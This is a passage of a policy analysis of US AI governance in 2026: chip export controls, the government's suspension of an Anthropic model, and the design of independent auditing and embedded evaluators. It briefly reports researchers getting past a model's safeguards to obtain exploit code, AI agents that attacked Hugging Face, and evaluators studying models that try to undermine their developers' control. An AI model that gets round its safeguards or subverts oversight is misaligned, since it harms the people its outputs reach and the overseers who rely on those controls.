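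The Trump administration has since loosened the controls. Around January 2026, it let Nvidia sell Chinese buyers the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that one condition was adequate supply in the US. Nvidia still cannot sell China its two newer chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Chinese developers have ways around these limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese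 firms. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, adds that a data centre may need a licence even for chips it already has.

### Did the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

Huang has argued for years that bans force Chinese companies to innovate, while sales keep them dependent on American technology. DeepSeek is the best evidence for the first claim. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained its V3 model for about $5.6 million on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for China. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level code to cope with this. Developers with unrestricted chips had less reason to do that work, so the controls probably changed what DeepSeek's staff worked on.

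Other parts of DeepSeek's efficiency are harder to credit to the controls. V3 activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each word, but the French company Mistral, which faced no restrictions on buying chips, had released a model with a similar design a year earlier. The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run, not the earlier research or the purchase of the chips.

A more efficient method does not make up for a shortage of chips if rivals can copy it. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a Chinese developer with 10,000 chips has the equivalent of 20,000. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American developer with 100,000 chips can soon have the equivalent of 200,000, and the gap is still ten to one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests the controls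 were an obstacle.

The evidence on domestic chips is also mixed. After the US allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China, according to a filing Nvidia made in August 2026. This counts against the argument that sales kept China dependent, since Chinese companies should then have returned to Nvidia. China had also set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the controls. So even if the earlier bans taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, as Huang could argue, they can at most have accelerated an existing policy.

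Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January that the US should not sell chips to China because sales would boost the Chinese chip industry. Huang predicts the opposite. Testing these predictions would require comparing orders for Chinese-made AI chips when Chinese buyers could freely import American chips with orders when they could not. The year 2026 is a poor test because Beijing imposed its own limits.

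### Who gains from chip limits

Both men's arguments serve their companies' interests. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Anthropic buys large numbers of chips and competes with Chinese developers, so a ban could leave more chips for Anthropic and fewer for its rivals. Neither company has had to give up anything obvious for its position, so the positions alone are weak evidence of motive.

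In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could export them. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with the White House's support, that got the proposal removed from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At a December hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the proposal.

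This looks more like corrosive capture than most of the disputes over AI safety bills. Nvidia campaigned against a specific measure, and negotiators removed it. Huang did give a public-interest reason at the time, calling the bill "detrimental" to the US. A year later, his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) included the principle that America should always have the most advanced chips first, which was the bill's purpose. He told Banks that he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details. It is unclear how far Nvidia persuaded the White House, which may have wanted the sales anyway.

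In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add three more bills to the defence bill, and Beijing called the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The table lists the terms as Eastland reported them in December.

| Bill | What it would do | Companies most directly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips | Nvidia and AMD |
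| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia, AMD and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). This time they appear to have failed. Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval the bills needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three in the final defence package. They are not yet law, because both houses still have to pass the negotiated text. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to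 Senate* reports that the Senate could not agree to start debating one. Congress has, however, passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The makers of chip machinery did better than Nvidia. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing some of the machines they had already sold to China. The December text allows this servicing with US permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

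In the scenario presented in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Nvidia's failure has little to do with the merits of the bills. Huang resigns for 11 days in November after admitting to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over exports. She is suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and Huang denies giving her any confidential information. Senator Elizabeth Warren says the main questions are how Huang put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that". Nvidia had won the same argument a year earlier, but after the scandal it can't find enough allies.

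Nvidia began to change its conduct before any of the bills passed. It now requires some cloud companies outside the US to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for locating chips. It has also created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. The investigations gave it reasons to do this even without new laws. Still, the software weakens an earlier claim by an industry group Nvidia belongs to, which had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible.

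### How the government halted Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

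On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

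Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, while an ordinary regulation usually requires public notice and comment, according to Lawfare. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had already used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Applying the method to people who use a model online was new, and its legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The meaning of "release" is also a problem. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology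 itself. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but not the model's weights or source code.

The government's best answer is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the US the version of an ordinary program that runs on a customer's computer does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

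### What the government was worried about

The letter gave no details of the danger and, according to Gizmodo, did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique for getting around its safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

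Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tried could produce the same attack demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, several of which are sold to the public, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, whereas the government has published nothing comparable.

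The worry was still reasonable in one respect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. An official who learned that someone had bypassed them could fear that a better technique would expose much more, even if the first had exposed very little. Whether 18 days without the model was proportionate depends on how likely such a technique was, and neither side has published an estimate.

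In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. He was answering a question about a Wall Street Journal report, which he would not confirm or deny, that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so it had commercial reasons both to support and to oppose the order. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

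The government may have had other motives. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and officials had then labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes that conflict as a likely factor in the suspension. Because the government has not published its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a safety decision or a punishment.

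### The terms of Fable's return

The Commerce Department allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and Fable 5's users then receive an answer from an older model.

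Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with its own staff helping to run tests. It would quickly report to them any serious ways around its safeguards. It would set up teams for joint research and give them computing power. It would also help write a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Some of this extended work that Anthropic was already doing, and the company presents all of it as commitments rather than conditions, so it is hard to know what Lutnick insisted on. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) concludes that the immediate crisis has passed but the terms of the resolution still need scrutiny.

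Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It scores how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic therefore has something to gain from the scale, though officials could also use it to identify serious discoveries.

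### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI changed its plans before Fable 5 had returned. On 26 June it announced that its next model, GPT-5.6, would at first go only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". On X he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

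The request followed an executive order of 2 June in which President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Officials had not yet worked out how the scheme would operate, but The Decoder reports that Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Few companies would treat the scheme as optional, given that Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the voluntary route.

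### A published rule and a private letter

Under California's SB 53, a large developer knows what it must publish and how large a fine it risks, so it can work out how to comply. A company has no such notice before it receives a private letter imposing export controls, yet the letter can cost it far more than an SB 53 fine.

Consider a developer deciding whether to accept a limited launch like OpenAI's. Let D be the profit it loses by limiting the launch, S the profit it would lose if the government halted the model after a full launch, and h the amount by which the limited launch reduces the probability of a halt. A company that cares only about profit accepts when

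D < h × S

Suppose, using invented figures, that a limited launch lasts 14 days and costs $5 million a day, because most customers keep using the previous model. A halt lasts 18 days and costs $20 million a day, because customers have already built products on the new model. The limited launch then costs $70 million (D) and the halt costs $360 million (S), so the company accepts a limited launch if it reduces the chance of a halt by more than about 19 percentage points. Before June 2026, no government had halted an American model in this way, and few developers would have estimated h to be that high. Afterwards that estimate was plausible, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6 although nobody had shown that the model was unsafe.

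The calculation is the same whatever lowers the risk of a halt. Under a published rule, a company lowers that risk by running the required tests. When officials have discretion, better safeguards may help, but so may a good lobbyist, a friendly relationship with the commerce secretary or a more modest announcement. When Anthropic launched its first Mythos model in April, it emphasised the model's cybersecurity risks, and The Decoder traces the government's interest to that launch. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less about what their models can do.

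Companies also cannot be sure that cooperation will protect them. Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and The Information reports that US authorities did not object when the company told them about the planned release. In Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), Brad Carson of Public First told CNN that the result was "an ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach". Anthropic is a major donor to Carson's network, but two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised similar concerns in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. The letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, asked what criteria he had used, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether he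 had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether other developers would receive similar orders.

Discretion has advantages. BIS acted within three days of Fable 5's release, faster than any legislature could have written a rule. A fixed test of danger goes out of date almost as fast as a compute threshold. Published rules do not always last either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued one that would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later. Jay Obernolte, one of the four signatories, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, whose suspension power would keep much of the speed of discretion while giving developers a legal standard to argue about.

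The Fable order could entrench leading companies, although it does not fit the usual account of capture because the government used its power against one of them. Anthropic got its model back after offering staff, research teams and computing power. A start-up with 30 employees would have much less to offer and might run out of money before the 18 days were over.

### Open weights and the companies that compete with them

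Lutnick could halt Fable 5 with one letter because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. He could not have done the same to an open-weight model, since people who have downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer does. People who want to restrict open weights mainly cite this and how cheaply anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards. Export law is also poorly suited to open weights because it exempts software that is already widely available, so any control would have to apply before release.

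The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, is among the critics who say such restrictions would remove the closed companies' cheapest competitors. Open-source developers made a similar objection to licensing proposals in 2023. The commercial stakes are easy to see. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Suppose a closed model costs $10 for a given amount of work and an open one costs $2 but is good enough for only 80 per cent of a customer's tasks. By using both, the customer pays an average of $3.60. If a law removes the open model, the customer pays $10, and the closed company gets all of the business instead of a fifth of it. (Some customers would simply buy less.)

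OpenAI made the most direct request of this kind. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, it described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and suggested that the US and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. DeepSeek had become one of OpenAI's cheapest rivals only two months earlier, when its R1 model attracted worldwide attention. But OpenAI did not oppose open weights in general, and it released open-weight models of its own that August.

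The privacy argument is strong for DeepSeek's app, which sends users' messages to a Chinese company. It is weak for weights that an American hospital downloads and runs on its own computers, because no data has to leave the hospital, though a hidden flaw in the weights would still be a danger. A request to restrict DeepSeek purely for privacy would distinguish between the app and the weights, while one meant to exclude a competitor would cover both.

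A ban on using Chinese models would also do little to stop people with bad intentions. American businesses would obey it and buy from American developers, while a criminal could still use a copy from a foreign website. The ban would therefore provide most of the commercial benefit to American developers but only some of the safety benefit. Testing before release would address the danger more directly, but Congress cannot impose it on a developer in China. Chip limits at least make the next Chinese model harder to train. They also help Anthropic commercially, so preferring them to a ban does not prove the company's good faith.

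Nvidia has the opposite interest. Huang told the Senate that open models help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. Companies that run open models also need chips, and would keep buying them even if every closed developer designed its own.

Letters and drafts could help to separate these motives. It would count against a company if it asked for limits on open models but objected to the same tests for its own closed models, or if it wanted those limits to cover small, old open models that compete on price but add no new danger. Timing would also help, because a company that asked for a restriction before it faced a serious open competitor would be more believable than one that first raised the danger after losing customers.

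Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks, which gives a low score to abilities that people can already get elsewhere, offers another test for whether to restrict an open-weight model. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If the availability of this ability elsewhere made Amazon's discovery a weak reason to withdraw Fable 5, then the same ability is a weak reason to restrict a new open-weight model that can do no more than the ones people have already downloaded. The case for restricting an open-weight model with the full abilities of Mythos 5 is much stronger, because nobody could withdraw it once it was released.

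## Independent audits and who gets to be the auditor

After the US government halted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tested weaker models itself and reported that they could do the same things. An outside auditor could have run those tests with less at stake in the result. By the end of 2026, legislators in Illinois and California had turned to outside auditors, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let some of these auditors work inside their companies.

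An audit is useful only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that reports too much. The most important details are therefore who selects the auditor, who pays, who grants any licence and who can end the arrangement.

### State laws and the bargain in SB 813

Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits of large developers from 2028, similar to the annual audit in Congress's FRONTIER Act. It goes further than California's SB 53, which lost its audit requirement before it passed.

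California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on private auditing. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began in 2025 as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by auditors. Enrolment makes auditors easier to find and complain about, but it is weaker than a licence they have to earn.

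State Senator Jerry McNerney's more ambitious first draft of SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers could have chosen which body to use. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence, for example if it lost its independence from the AI industry. In return for this oversight, a certified developer would have had a safe harbour from lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by its model.

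That is close to the exchange Ball proposed in 2025, while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigned for SB 813. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since rejected such an exchange. In his second essay on the pace of AI development, which TheZvi quotes, he supports independently audited risk reports but writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". A liability shield would most benefit the developers with the most customers and the most money to lose in court, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want the protection Amodei rejects.

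In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and offers no liability protection in return.

### Why governments might license private auditors

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could keep up with AI. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate soon applies to a version nobody uses. He would instead have auditors examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. The government could license several auditing bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Participation would be voluntary, so the scheme would also have to compete with ordinary law. Participants would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection laws.

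Competition between auditors could also reward the most lenient one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits that would cost it an average of $40 million a year. A strict auditor would require $30 million of extra safety work and a lenient one would require none. If both certificates offer the same protection, a company that cares only about profit will choose the lenient auditor unless officials are more than 75 per cent likely to cancel that auditor's certificates ($30 million divided by $40 million).

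Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. Any such safeguard works only if officials can recognise a lenient auditor, which is difficult if the government licensed private auditors because it lacked the expertise to do the audits itself.

### Why a flat fee fails, and so does a bounty

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used evolutionary game theory to study how governments should pay private auditors. They modelled a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a private regulator to show that it meets them. In their simulations, 50 regulators and 50 companies tended to copy the peers who earned the most.

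Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down. Some companies always take precautions, some never do, and others do only if their auditor is good enough to catch them when they don't. Whether a payment scheme works depends on this last group.

The table shows an auditor's profit from such a company, using the paper's main values and treating each unit as $1 million. Careful auditing costs $1 million more than careless auditing, careless auditors never catch anything, and the government offers $1.2 million.

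| How the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for every company audited | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour | −$1 million | $0 |
| Fee that the government takes back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour | $0.2 million | $0 |

An auditor paid a flat fee earns the same amount whether or not it does the job well, and careful work costs more, so carelessness is more profitable. Raising the fee, even tenfold, doesn't change this.

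Bounties discourage careful auditing, even though they look like a better use of public money because the government pays only for results. A company behaves safely when it knows a careful auditor is watching, so the auditor finds nothing and collects no bounty. Auditors then stop investing in careful work, and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a careful auditor would still collect nothing while the company behaves safely.

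Bova and colleagues recommend the refundable fee, which they call a "vigilant incentive". Here the careful auditor earns money for deterring unsafe behaviour, and the careless one has to give its fee back. In their model, careful auditing pays when

g > k / (1 − q²)

where g is the fee, k is the extra cost of careful auditing, and q is the probability that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company. The model matches companies in pairs, so q² is the probability of catching two unsafe competitors. If q is zero, the fee has to exceed $1 million. If a careless auditor would catch half of unsafe companies by luck, it keeps its fee more often, and the government has to offer more than $1.33 million.

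Even with this incentive, some auditors in the simulations became complacent after companies started behaving safely. Paying auditors much more reduced this complacency but encouraged strict auditing where risks were low, which slowed companies for little benefit. For similar reasons, a careful auditor that caught about 60 per cent of unsafe companies gave better results than one that caught nearly all of them.

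Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the government discovers every failure an auditor misses. In practice, officials might learn only about failures that cause public harm. If they discovered one in five, a careless auditor would usually keep its fee, and the fee would have to exceed $5 million to make spending $1 million on careful auditing worthwhile. So the government still needs its own inspectors or another way to check auditors' work. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that large AI companies may plan ahead more than the companies in their model, which mostly learn by imitation.

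### Pollution auditors and credit rating agencies

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the study (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

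The regulator assigned auditors to this group at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians went back to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also received more money if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants.

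A flat fee fails in Bova and colleagues' model, but a fixed fee worked in Gujarat, probably because someone was checking the auditors. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so auditors gained nothing from inventing violations. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

AI regulators could copy the central fund fairly easily, by charging developers a levy and paying auditors out of it. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder because few organisations can test a frontier model. Repeating an auditor's work is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, though a second evaluator could run its own tests if it had access to the same model and records.

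Credit rating agencies show how badly the usual arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to a more generous one. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Even honest agencies would have overrated some of these securities, because few people in the industry expected house prices to fall so far nationwide.

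The ratings also had legal value, because regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. A buyer could therefore want a triple-A rating without much caring whether it was accurate. The safe harbour in SB 813's first draft could have had the same effect on safety certificates, because a certified developer would get the legal protection whether or not the certificate was accurate.

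### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers have tested AI models for years, but mostly on terms that the developers could change at any time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as saying that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic consisted of informal pilots and that it did not yet have formal arrangements with either company.

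Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

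Amodei made a similar proposal on 12 September 2026, committing Anthropic to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government supervisor, either developer can end its arrangement with an evaluator.

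Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both developers wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

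The other evaluators have less freedom. The table combines the terms reported by Reuters, by Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
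| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons risks | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results about internal-only models |
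| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

The developers chose all of these evaluators, and no government body licensed them. METR is also working at OpenAI on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

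### How far OpenAI's access falls short

In November, OpenAI announced its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some of the access is valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for models' attempts to subvert controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo will also be able to examine some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

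An ordinary employee has much more freedom than the evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have real permission to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This will discourage an engineer who wants to report a manager's mistake. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them.

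Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer says a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If there is no written record and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can report only that the company declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, acknowledges that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more information, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

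The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a developer's most capable models may be unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could lead OpenAI to fix a problem, but customers and legislators would not learn about it from the published report.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Companies also have legitimate reasons for some restrictions, since a visitor with full access could leak the methods behind a model worth billions of dollars.

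Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but did not keep Altman's promise. He notes that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge, which went further. Anthropic has come closer to employee-like access, but only for METR. Because the companies made the promise themselves, they can decide how much of it to keep.

### METR's links to Anthropic's investors and staff

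The investor David Sacks attacked the plan soon after Amodei published it. In a post quoted by Townhall, he told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Townhall column is a poor source for this claim, because its author admits that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it, but other documents support parts of the charge.

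According to its website, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it does accept large amounts of free access to their models. METR also states in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for risk assessments.

Those rules do not exclude outside investors in AI companies. METR's listed support includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which largely distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and funding from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another investor. METR's list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute, among others, and doesn't give amounts.

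A more widely shared accusation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in that round. The Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim but does not verify it. METR's website does not list either organisation among its supporters. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation, and Moskovitz has said that they belong entirely to his foundation and that he does not personally benefit from them.

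METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. Protos also doubles that figure to get $142 million a year, but donors may intend the money to last several years.

METR's personal connections to AI companies are easier to establish. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Accounting firms normally keep auditors away from a client if they have lived with or dated the people whose work they are checking. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw under this standard.

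METR replies that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its reports. The day before Anthropic announced its access, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Readers can discount a favourable report if they know about a conflict, but disclosing it does not make a researcher more willing to publish findings that would embarrass a friend.

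It is unclear which way the donors' influence would push. A donor whose fortune depends on Anthropic might prefer a lenient evaluator. But Tallinn has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, and someone with that concern might want a strict one. The links show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding because of it.

Accenture has a more direct financial conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy for its work as an evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead that work. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership in December 2025 and now run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and Accenture probably wouldn't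 meet that standard. Transluce, by contrast, is not accepting a fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the cost of computing.

Goodfire's problem is different because a developer might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator that could sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that a sale was not its priority. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the developers they evaluate, but that rule would not cover a future takeover.

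### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

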